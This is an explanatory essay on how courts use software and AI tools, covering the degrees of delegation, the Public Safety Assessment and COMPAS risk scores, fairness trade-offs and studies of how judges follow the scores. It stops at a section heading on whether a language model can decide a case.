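# Delegating judicial decisions to algorithms, and the place of juries in courts that use AI

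## Who decides what in a court, and where does software come in?

Courts in many countries use software for work that ranges from transcribing hearings to estimating whether a defendant will offend again. Much of this work is clerical, but some tools influence judicial decisions. Delegation means letting a tool settle part or all of a decision that the law gives to a person. A rule may openly allow this, or the person may habitually defer to the tool's output. Either way, it becomes harder to tell who is deciding and who should answer for a wrong result. Criminal cases add a complication because in England, the United States, Australia and other common-law countries, a jury of ordinary citizens, rather than an official, may decide whether the defendant in a serious trial is guilty.

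### The stages of a criminal case

Suppose police in England arrest a man for a street robbery that left the victim seriously injured. Different people make the six decisions between his arrest and his release from prison.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | A prosecutor (the police, for many minor offences) | A realistic prospect of conviction, and a public interest in prosecuting | No public reasons |
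| Bail | Magistrates or a judge | Release, unless there are substantial grounds to expect flight, new offences or interference with witnesses | Yes, if the court refuses bail |
| Plea | The defendant | His own free choice | None |
| Verdict | A jury in the Crown Court; magistrates or a district judge in the lower court | Proof that leaves the fact-finder sure of guilt | None from a jury; brief reasons from magistrates or a judge |
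| Sentence | The judge or magistrates | The range in the statute, and sentencing guidelines | Yes, in open court |
| Parole | The Parole Board, for life sentences and for some dangerous offenders | Whether public protection still requires prison | Yes, in writing |

American law divides the work in much the same way. A prosecutor needs only probable cause to bring a charge, which is a lower bar than the English test. In federal felony cases, a grand jury, a panel of citizens meeting in private, must normally approve the charge too. A federal judge who detains a defendant before trial must give written reasons. Before accepting a guilty plea, a judge must check that it is voluntary and has some basis in fact. Many such pleas follow a bargain with the prosecutor. Parole differs from state to state, and Congress abolished it for federal crimes from late 1987 onwards.

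Judges and parole boards have to give reasons for their decisions, which allows others to find mistakes, but prosecutors and juries mostly do not. If a judge relied on software in sentencing, the reasons should show it, and the defendant can appeal on that ground. A prosecutor who relied on software to choose the charge may leave no public trace of it.

### Juries, lay judges and judges who sit alone

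Lawyers call whoever decides what happened in a case the fact-finder. A jury is a fact-finder made up of citizens, usually twelve, whom the court draws at random for a single trial. The judge rules on which evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them. Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor who has also sat as a part-time Crown Court judge, adds in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that the judge is responsible for the jurors' welfare. The jurors then deliberate in private and return a general verdict, which is only "guilty" or "not guilty". In the United States, all the jurors must agree to convict someone of a serious crime. An English judge can accept a majority of ten out of twelve once the jury has had time to try for unanimity. An acquittal is nearly always final.

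In Germany and Japan, citizens who hold no legal office serve as lay judges and decide cases together with professional judges. In Japan, six citizens normally sit with three professionals on the most serious charges. In Germany, a common arrangement for mid-level crime is two lay judges and one professional. They discuss guilt and sentence together, and the professionals write a reasoned judgment afterwards. Unlike jurors, who deliberate without the judge, lay judges hear the professional's view of the file while they are making up their minds, including any view the professional formed with the help of software.

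A judge can also be the only fact-finder, and then usually gives reasons for the verdict. In England's lower criminal courts, either three lay magistrates or one district judge presides, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* page. Like jurors, the magistrates are citizens, but they hold a standing office and hear many cases.

Juries decide a small share of criminal cases. For July to September 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025) reports 3,798 defendants in England and Wales who pleaded not guilty and had a jury trial. That was 19 percent of the defendants who entered a plea in the Crown Court, where 62 percent pleaded guilty to every charge. But the Crown Court handles mainly serious crime, and most defendants never get there. In the same three months, 196,456 people went through the Single Justice Procedure, in which one magistrate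 uses only the papers to decide cases about minor offences such as speeding. They made up 62 percent of defendants in the magistrates' courts, excluding breaches of earlier orders and cases that went up to the Crown Court. Based on these figures, a little over 1 percent of defendants across the two levels of court had a jury trial.

The American share is also low. In the federal courts, about nine in ten defendants plead guilty and roughly two in a hundred go to trial, some before a judge alone. State courts handle far more prosecutions and keep their own counts, so there is no complete national figure, but the states that publish figures tend to report similarly low shares.

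The English share may still fall. Ministers had planned to let judges sit alone in more Crown Court trials to reduce a backlog of nearly 81,000 cases. On 4 October 2026 they abandoned most of that plan, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). The remaining changes would let judges hear long and technical fraud cases without a jury and give courts the final say on where a case is heard, so a defendant could no longer insist on a jury for a relatively minor charge. These changes depend on a bill that returns to the House of Commons on 13 October.

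### Where the tools sit

Police and prosecutors can use software in the robbery case before it reaches court. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals*, a survey of practice in Victoria and abroad, describes several programs for sifting evidence. Police in Toronto are testing one that searches video for objects or licence plates and passes what it flags to an investigator. Victoria's Office of Public Prosecutions built a tool in 2024 that summarised police files and arranged the evidence in a chart. The Dutch prosecution service uses a program that indicates how a case might end in court, a task closer to the prosecutor's own judgement than charting evidence.

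The usual tool in bail, sentencing and parole decisions is a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. Software calculates the score by giving numerical values to facts about the person, weighting them and adding them up. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that most of these tools are much simpler than modern neural networks. The best known is COMPAS, which American courts use in sentencing and, according to Buckland, in bail decisions. Software that recommends sentences is rarer. Developers in Papua New Guinea have a prototype that predicts a range of sentences for the judge to consider. Judges in New South Wales can consult a database of past sentences, which contains no AI but also gives them a figure to start from.

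Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise, argue and draft in ordinary language. Courts are using or exploring them for work surrounding the hearing. Judges in England and Wales have access to a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat and can use it to condense long documents. Singapore's judiciary has experimented with using them to draft judgments and calls the results promising, though questions of public trust remain open. The High Court of Australia planned a narrower pilot for 2025, in which a program would edit judgments that a judge had already written. Victoria's Juries Commissioner has suggested accessibility aids for jurors, such as live captions for those who are hard of hearing.

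Where courts have fully automated decisions, they have done so in small, repetitive matters that juries do not hear. The Commission mentions Chinese "smart courts" that automate judgments in some cases and local courts in Argentina that use an AI-based tool to issue rulings in tax foreclosures. It found that AI in online dispute resolution had so far helped the parties take part but had not produced final outcomes. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, for instance, uses software to guide people through questions, forms and negotiation, and a human member decides whatever they cannot settle.

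### Four degrees of delegation

In *AI for Judges*, a framework for American judges, Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2021) ask whether an AI system augments, informs or supplants a human decision. A scale of four degrees is more useful for courts, because much depends on what happens when nobody intervenes.

At the lowest degree of delegation, software gives the judge information. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart uses an assistant called OLGA to search and sort the files in thousands of lawsuits over diesel emissions, where a complaint often runs to more than 100 pages. The judge finds the relevant passage sooner but still has to decide what follows from it.

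At the next degree of delegation, the tool recommends a decision. The Papua New Guinea prototype would give the judge a recommended range of sentences. The judge could accept or reject the range, but would now have it as a reference point when choosing a sentence.

At the third degree, the tool decides unless someone overrides it. Estonia has considered something close to this for its order-for-payment procedure, a short route for collecting undisputed debts that handles about half of the country's civil cases. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) sets out a plan to automate the procedure. At the time, court officials ran it with software that already generated and sent all the documents. Debtors can take a claim out of the procedure by objecting, but if they didn't, the automatic result would stand.

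At the highest degree of delegation, the tool decides alone, as Poland's Random Allocation of Judges System does when it chooses which judge hears a case. It does not decide the verdict, but Buckland points out that allocation can influence an outcome indirectly, because judges differ in expertise and bias. The Polish authorities have not published the source code, and in one instance the system gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others.

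The usual example, Estonia's "robot judge", is a mistake. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design an artificial judge for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story, and Buckland's paper also cites it. In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. Its machine-learning work at the time consisted of two projects, one to transcribe hearings and the other to remove names from published decisions. *Robot judge*, a note by the law firm Ellex, also reports no AI judges in use there. *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (Mystal, *The Nation*, April 2026) still said that Estonia was using AI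 judges for small claims.

Mystal reports the Chinese government's claim that AI adjudicates millions of cases a year and that 98 percent of the rulings are not appealed. He does not explain how much human judges review those rulings, and nobody can place the system on the scale without that detail. The 98 percent figure would be the same whether judges read each draft or approved drafts in batches.

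### Who signs and whose judgement counts

The person who signs an order has formal control over the decision, while actual control belongs to whoever's judgement changes the outcome. Usually the signer has both. Delegation by habit occurs when the signer has only formal control.

A judge who sees a risk score in each of a hundred bail cases and departs from it in two has formal control of all hundred decisions. Her rate of agreement alone does not show whether the software decided the other ninety-eight, since she might have reached the same results without it. To find out, a researcher would have to compare what judges do in similar cases with and without the score, or with a different score.

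A low degree of delegation also does not guarantee that the judge keeps actual control. A summary makes no recommendation, but if it leaves out the one witness who placed the defendant elsewhere, and the judge reads only the summary, the omission may decide the case. Nobody would have overruled the judge, and the judge's reasons would not reveal the omission.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Much of the early research concerned pilots, who sometimes followed a faulty instruction from the cockpit computer and sometimes overlooked a problem because no alarm had sounded. Similarly, a court might adopt a wrong score or overlook a witness whom the summary left out. Checking the output itself can expose a wrong score, but someone has to go back to the full file to discover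 the omitted witness.

The usual safeguard is human oversight, a requirement that a person review a tool's output and be able to reject it. In principle, this keeps the third and fourth degrees out of serious cases. But the more control people exert while using a tool, the less they gain from its speed. Baker and colleagues call this the "centaur's dilemma", after the military's image of man and machine as one creature. If a court buys a summarising tool to save reading time but still requires the judge to read everything, it saves no reading time. If it relaxes that requirement, the judge may start to approve the tool's output without properly reviewing it.

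### How widely courts use AI

The best recent figures on judges' use of AI come from a December 2025 survey of American federal judges. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), researchers asked a random sample of 502 judges about general chatbots and legal research products with built-in AI, and 112 replied. The researchers did not ask about risk scores, so the results concern language models and provide little evidence about bail or sentencing software.

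LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 61.6 percent of the federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 5.4 percent used AI daily, and another 17 percent used it weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent, followed by document review, at 15.5 percent. Only 1.8 percent used AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents. About five judges (4.5 percent) said they used AI to "inform" decisions, and about two (1.8 percent) said they used it to "make" them.

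These numbers are uncertain because fewer than a quarter of the sample answered, and judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The answers also varied with the question. When the researchers listed products by name, 38.4 percent of judges said they never used any of them at work, but when the researchers asked about tasks, 50.9 percent said they did not use AI. Perhaps some judges do not think of a feature inside a familiar legal database as AI.

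AI use also varied by type of judge, which matters for criminal cases. Bankruptcy judges, who try no crimes, were the most frequent users, with 32.2 percent using AI for work daily or weekly. Among district judges, who preside over federal criminal trials and pass sentence, 13.9 percent used it that often and 46.5 percent never used it. Magistrate judges, who handle much of the federal bail work, fell in between, at 21.9 percent.

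Official accounts from elsewhere describe similar restraint. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found no evidence that judges in Victoria use AI to reach decisions or form their reasons, and the guidelines of the state's Supreme Court and County Court rule out any present use for either purpose. Victorian courts have mostly tried AI for transcription. In one pilot, about eight judicial officers of the Magistrates' Court tested a speech-to-text program, and 38 percent of users judged its accuracy unsatisfactory. In England, the government intends to use AI to help list cases for hearing. A European count cited by the Commission had reached 160 AI tools in courts and tribunals internationally, but such a count treats a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours the same as a program that drafts rulings.

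All of this depends on what judges and courts know about their own practice, and judges do not always know what happens in their chambers. LawNext reports that judges in the federal survey put their staff's rate of AI use for research at 39.8 percent, about ten percentage points above their own. One judge wrote of the staff, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." Another described a law clerk who researched and wrote a memo herself and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI program for one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist.

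## How does a risk score work, and do judges follow it?

Courts had risk scores long before they had language models, and researchers know far more about how judges use the scores. The best evidence concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive when they decide on release shortly after an arrest. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid scientists to develop the PSA. Its formula is public, so anyone can trace how a defendant's record becomes the score the judge sees, and who made each choice along the way.

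### From nine facts to a release level

The PSA estimates how likely a person awaiting trial is to miss a court hearing, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for a violent offence. It uses nine facts: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours (minor crimes), for felonies (serious ones) and for violence, missed hearings in the past two years, missed hearings before that, and any earlier sentence of imprisonment. It does not use race or sex.

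Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts use the tool, says that in most places court staff look up these facts in local databases and record, for example, whether the current offence counts as violent. Software then adds up the points. The initiative's rules, *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), forbid staff to add them up by hand, because people make mistakes.

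Suppose the man in the robbery case had been arrested in an American county instead of in England. He is 22, has an unresolved shoplifting charge and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and missed one court hearing last year. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
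| Aged 22 | Not used | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | Not used | Not used | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | Not used |
| No felony or violent conviction, prison sentence or older missed hearing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **4** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **Violence flag** |

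The last row depends on a conversion table. For missed hearings, three or four points become a score of 4. For new arrests, seven or eight points become a score of 5, and nine to thirteen become a 6. For violence, the judge sees only a flag, which appears at four points or more, rather than a score on a six-point scale.

Each jurisdiction writes its own table to turn these results into recommended conditions of release, with one score down the side, the other across the top and a level of supervision in each square. In the Montana courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), the man's scores of 4 and 5 lead to Release Level 2. He would get reminders of his court dates and check in with a case manager at least once a month. Because the charge is violent and he has the flag, the judge could also require him to put up money before he leaves jail.

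New Orleans has treated the same scores very differently. The city's undated table, *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, puts him at Risk Level 4 out of 5, and the violence flag moves him up to 5. At that level, the table calls for a hearing on whether to detain him. If the judge releases him, he must meet a supervisor at least three times a month.

### Choices that come before the judge

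Without the pending shoplifting charge, the man would have four points for a new arrest instead of seven, his score would fall from 5 to 3, and he would lose the violence flag. Montana's table would place him at Release Level 1, with reminders but no check-ins, although the judge could still ask for money because robbery is a violent charge. The New Orleans table would place him at Level 3, with one meeting a month and no detention hearing.

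An accusation that no court has tested adds three points to the score, while a past felony conviction adds one. The developers set the points according to how strongly each fact was associated with the outcome in past cases, so the points don't measure blame. But a police officer or prosecutor who brings a weak charge in one case can still raise the defendant's score in the next.

The developers also chose the cut-offs. The man has exactly the four points that trigger the violence flag. If the developers had set the cut-off at five, he would have no flag, and New Orleans would have no reason to hold a detention hearing. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who would go on to commit violence, but also more of those who would not. No calculation can settle how many mistakes of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review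 of the research on risk scores and judges, call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical.

The tool's designers also had to decide what to predict. The new-arrest score counts any arrest during release, including one by summons, whether or not a conviction follows. An arrest for shoplifting counts the same as one for attempted murder, though a judge may care much more about the second. The violence flag only partly separates the two.

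The local table adds a committee's preferences to the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that a group of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, court staff and others decide which release conditions they would want for a typical person in each square. They may also write exceptions for certain charges, because the scores depend heavily on a person's record. For example, a 40-year-old with a clean record who is charged with murder gets no points on either six-point scale and only two for violence, which is too few to trigger a flag.

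The guide describes the PSA as information that a judge weighs with everything else, and states that it does not replace judicial discretion. But the guide also warns committees to limit departures from the standard levels, because too many exceptions would make decisions inconsistent. Judges still make the final decision, while much of the discretion moves to the committee.

The publisher has tried to limit what these tables recommend. Its 2022 best practices say that a table should never include detention or money bail. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's earlier *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021) also told courts to drop automatic increases for certain charges and to avoid colours such as red and orange. Courts must use the nine facts and their points, but they don't have to follow this advice, and Montana's 2026 table still lists money bail as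 a possible condition at its highest level.

The same score can correspond to different arrest rates in different places. In Montana cases that closed between 2023 and 2025, 57 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 stayed arrest-free. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix* gives 74 percent for the same score. Even at Boone County's highest score, 6, 70 percent of people stayed arrest-free, compared with 62 percent of people who scored 4 in Montana. Differences in policing, supervision or the length of cases may explain part of the gap. A judge who moved from one place to the other would be wrong to assume that a 5 meant the same risk of arrest.

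### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

Equivant, formerly called Northpointe, sells COMPAS and publishes little about how it works, so nobody outside the company could do the sum above for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct the method suggest it is close to a weighted sum, like the PSA. COMPAS may therefore be no more sophisticated than the PSA. They could identify only one risk tool in use as advanced machine learning, the one used by Pennsylvania's parole board.

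Secrecy still makes a practical difference to a defendant. If court staff wrongly record a second missed hearing on a PSA report, his lawyer can correct the entry and recalculate the score. With COMPAS, the lawyer can dispute the entry but cannot show how much it affected the score, because the formula is secret. In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in Communications of the ACM, a group of computer scientists argue that courts should not use tools whose logic the judge and the defendant cannot follow. They want a clear description of the method and independent tests of whether it performs as its developers claim, but they do not insist on publishing source code. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016), letting a sentencing judge consider a COMPAS score despite the secrecy.

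The best-known argument about COMPAS concerns race and does not depend on knowing the formula. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues. They had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. The journalists concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

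Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race, and that COMPAS scores did. By ProPublica's own count, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why both sides' numbers could be right. If two groups reoffend at different rates and an imperfect tool's warnings are equally reliable for both, the tool's false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same across the groups.

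In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 people. In group A, 50 percent will reoffend, and in group B, 30 percent will. In each group, a tool flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone with a flag | 500 | 300 |
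| People with a flag who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False-positive rate** | **200 of 500, or 40%** | **120 of 700, or about 17%** |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people who get a flag. It is more than twice as high in group A, even though the flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. The general rule is:

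false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who get a flag. In the example, v and c are both 0.6, so the last two factors multiply to 0.4. For group A, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the answer is 40 percent. For group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.3 divided by 0.7, so the answer is about 17 percent.

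A designer could insist on equal false-positive rates instead, but a flag would then be a stronger warning about people in one group than in the other. Suppose a better tool for group A still caught 300 reoffenders but flagged only 17 percent of the people who would not reoffend, or about 86 people. About 78 percent of the flagged people in group A would then reoffend, against 60 percent in group B, and a judge who treated both alike would be too harsh on group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

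Which measure should take priority depends partly on a person's role in the case. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how often flags are right, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care how often people like him are flagged. The arithmetic also takes the 50 and 30 percent as given, but researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will therefore appear more likely to reoffend than people who behave the same way elsewhere.

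Much of the later research has leaned towards Northpointe's definition. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) of 11 studies of pretrial tools. It found that the tools generally performed similarly across racial groups, though three studies reported weaker predictions for defendants of colour. The review compared how reliable the scores were for each group, and comparing false-positive rates might have given a different result.

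None of these tools predicts very well. The same 2021 review covered six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found that the area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Coin-tossing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that untrained people recruited online could match COMPAS, but the participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. People did considerably worse in later experiments without that feedback.

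### What judges did in Kentucky and Virginia

People who argue about whether risk scores are fair tend to assume that the score decides what happens to the defendant. Kentucky provided an early test of that assumption. A 2011 law required judges there to consider a risk score in bail decisions and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason. Kentucky first used its own tool, then switched to the PSA in 2013.

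Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compared decisions before and after the law, using records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people released before trial rose only a little. The change then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and arrests during release also rose. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the fading effect suggests that judges had not handed their decisions to a formula.

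Judges also departed from the recommendation unevenly. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended lenient default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score. Judges in counties with larger white populations also adopted the new default more readily. An audit of the formula alone would have missed these differences in how judges used the scores.

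In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing to identify people convicted of felonies who could safely stay out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that sentences grew longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. They found no solid evidence that this reduced reoffending, and the scores' influence declined over the years.

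One reason was the judges' treatment of young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as grounds for leniency because they regard young people as less to blame. A Virginia judge who gave a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than his score suggested may have predicted the risk correctly but decided that his lesser blame mattered more. Race is harder to defend as a reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac also linked departures from the tool's advice to longer sentences for Black defendants.

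### Two randomised trials

Kentucky and Virginia changed their laws at the same time as their tools, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge the PSA report in some cases but not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the allocation was effectively random because court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. The allocation ran for 30 months from 2017, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which also notes that the original analysis covered only one judge.

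In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed whether judges in this trial demanded cash bail or released people on a signature bond, a written promise that requires no deposit. The data covered 1,891 first arrests. The researchers could calculate the PSA recommendation even when the judge had not seen it, so they could measure how often the two agreed without the judge seeing it. The last three rows below are calculated from their published case counts.

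| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail across all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision still matched it in seven cases out of ten. Showing the judge the report raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. The overall use of cash bail stayed almost the same, because the report led the judge to impose it on some people and spare about as many others.

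Even specialists can confuse these two rates. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70 percent of the time when they had not seen it, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give that figure as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with missing outcomes to find out whether the decisions improved. Researchers can check whether a released defendant missed a hearing or committed a crime, but if he stays in jail because he cannot pay bail, they cannot know what he would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects nearly every attempt to compare judges with algorithms.

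Random allocation lets researchers measure how the report changes the number of unnecessary cash bail decisions, even though they can't count those decisions directly. Suppose each half of the trial contained 700 people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If 600 of them got one when the judge had no report, then 100 got cash bail unnecessarily. If 580 got one when the judge had the report, then 120 got cash bail unnecessarily, so the report caused 20 extra mistakes. Researchers can find that difference by subtracting 580 from 600. They don't need to know the total of 700, because it is the same in both halves and cancels out.

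Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA automatically. They could calculate only a range, but it showed that automatically following the PSA would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge. They describe the data as interim and the results as an illustration of their method, so the final trial results could differ.

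A larger trial in four Utah counties gives a different impression of how much a score can influence judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 9,855 cases. Judges released 18.3 percent of people without cash bail when they did not have the PSA, and 23.6 percent when they did. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation made that decision only 20 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for judges who had seen it. These are raw percentages, and the paper mainly presents a statistical method rather than a full report on the trial. But with nearly 5,000 cases in each group, the gap between 18.3 and 23.6 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

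The score may have had more effect on release in Utah because judges there had little other information. They made this first decision online, from the charges, an officer's account of a paragraph or two and any criminal record they chose to look up, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. The Dane County judge, by contrast, held a hearing. The PSA was also generally harsher than the judge in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. Even in Utah, judges who saw a recommendation to release someone without bail rejected it in more than seven cases out of ten.

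Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research in 2026, mostly studies published between 2010 and 2025, and concluded that risk tools had so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They found no evidence that judges relied on the tools too much. One pooled analysis of 22 observational studies did link the tools to lower rates of imprisonment and reoffending, but it rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

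This is good evidence that judges do not simply approve whatever a risk tool suggests. It is weaker evidence about automation bias in particular cases, because an average can hide a judge who defers to the score on a busy afternoon and ignores it the next morning. Most of the studies also come from the United States, where judges had firm habits to return to from years of working without scores. Judges who have used a score since their first day on the bench might behave differently.

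### Would judges do better if they followed the score?

If judges predict badly, their resistance to the tools could lead to worse decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City, provides the strongest evidence for this. The researchers trained a machine-learning program on past cases and found that judges had trouble recognising the riskiest defendants. Judges released people with a predicted 75 percent risk of failure at nearly the same rate as people with a 48 percent risk. They often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and detained low-risk people who faced a serious one.

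The researchers dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people and a strict judge releases 80. The records show how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so the program can choose ten of them to detain, and the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to make assumptions, and they tested several.

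In the simulation, the program could have cut failures by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in failures, while also reducing racial disparities. Most of these failures were missed court dates rather than new offences. New York law at the time made the comparison between the program and judges cleaner than it would be in many other places, because judges deciding on bail could consider only the risk of missing court.

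This result conflicts less with the Dane County trial than it may seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues tested a program that was built from local data and could find complicated patterns, and they assumed that courts would follow its recommendations exactly. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a formula that scored nine facts using one national set of points, with a local rule for when to recommend cash bail, against one judge who might have been better than most. Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the New York data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing the decisions in which those errors occurred improved the results, but replacing every decision made them better or worse depending on the weight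 given to detention and to crime.

A court that uses a tool as advice needs to know whether judges improve on it when they overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined this in a sample of 62 bail judges. About 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 percent did better.

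Extra information collected from case reports suggests what the successful judges were doing. They were significantly less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict whether someone would misbehave. These explanations are tentative because there were only 62 judges, but they suggest that the usefulness of a right to override depends on the information judges bring to the decision. Requiring every judge to follow the score would have prevented many bad decisions in this court, but also the good ones made by a handful of judges.

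Even a more accurate risk score would not be enough to decide whether to set bail, because it estimates what will happen if the court releases someone without bail, not how bail would change that outcome. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant: people who would stay out of trouble either way, people whom bail would stop from offending, people who would offend regardless, and people whom bail would push into offending, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. Two defendants with the same score may belong to different groups, and cash bail makes sense only for the second group.

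Imai and colleagues used the Utah data to compare judges' decisions with and without the PSA under different assumptions about the harm done by bail and by crime. Decisions made with the PSA were more lenient, so they looked better the more harm the researchers attributed to cash bail. Under other assumptions, the data did not show whether judges decided better with or without it. The trial can show how a score changed judges' decisions, but whether the change was an improvement depends on how much unnecessary detention is worth accepting to prevent a crime.

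### Warnings to judges in China

American risk tools compare a defendant with earlier defendants, whereas some Chinese courts have used software that compares a judge's decisions with those of earlier judges. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Chinese courts adopted automated analysis of past judgments to monitor judges and make their decisions more uniform. The software can find similar cases and warn a judge whose proposed decision departs from them. The judge can still impose a different sentence, so the warning is formally only advice.

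A Chinese judge who ignores a deviation warning is out of line with colleagues, in a system that also uses such data for supervision, whereas an American judge who ignores the PSA is disagreeing with a prediction about a defendant. A sentence that matches past cases may also be wrong, because earlier judges may have shared a mistake or the new case may have an unusual feature that the software does not record. Stern and colleagues caution that the underlying data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested.

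## Can a language model decide a case as a judge would?

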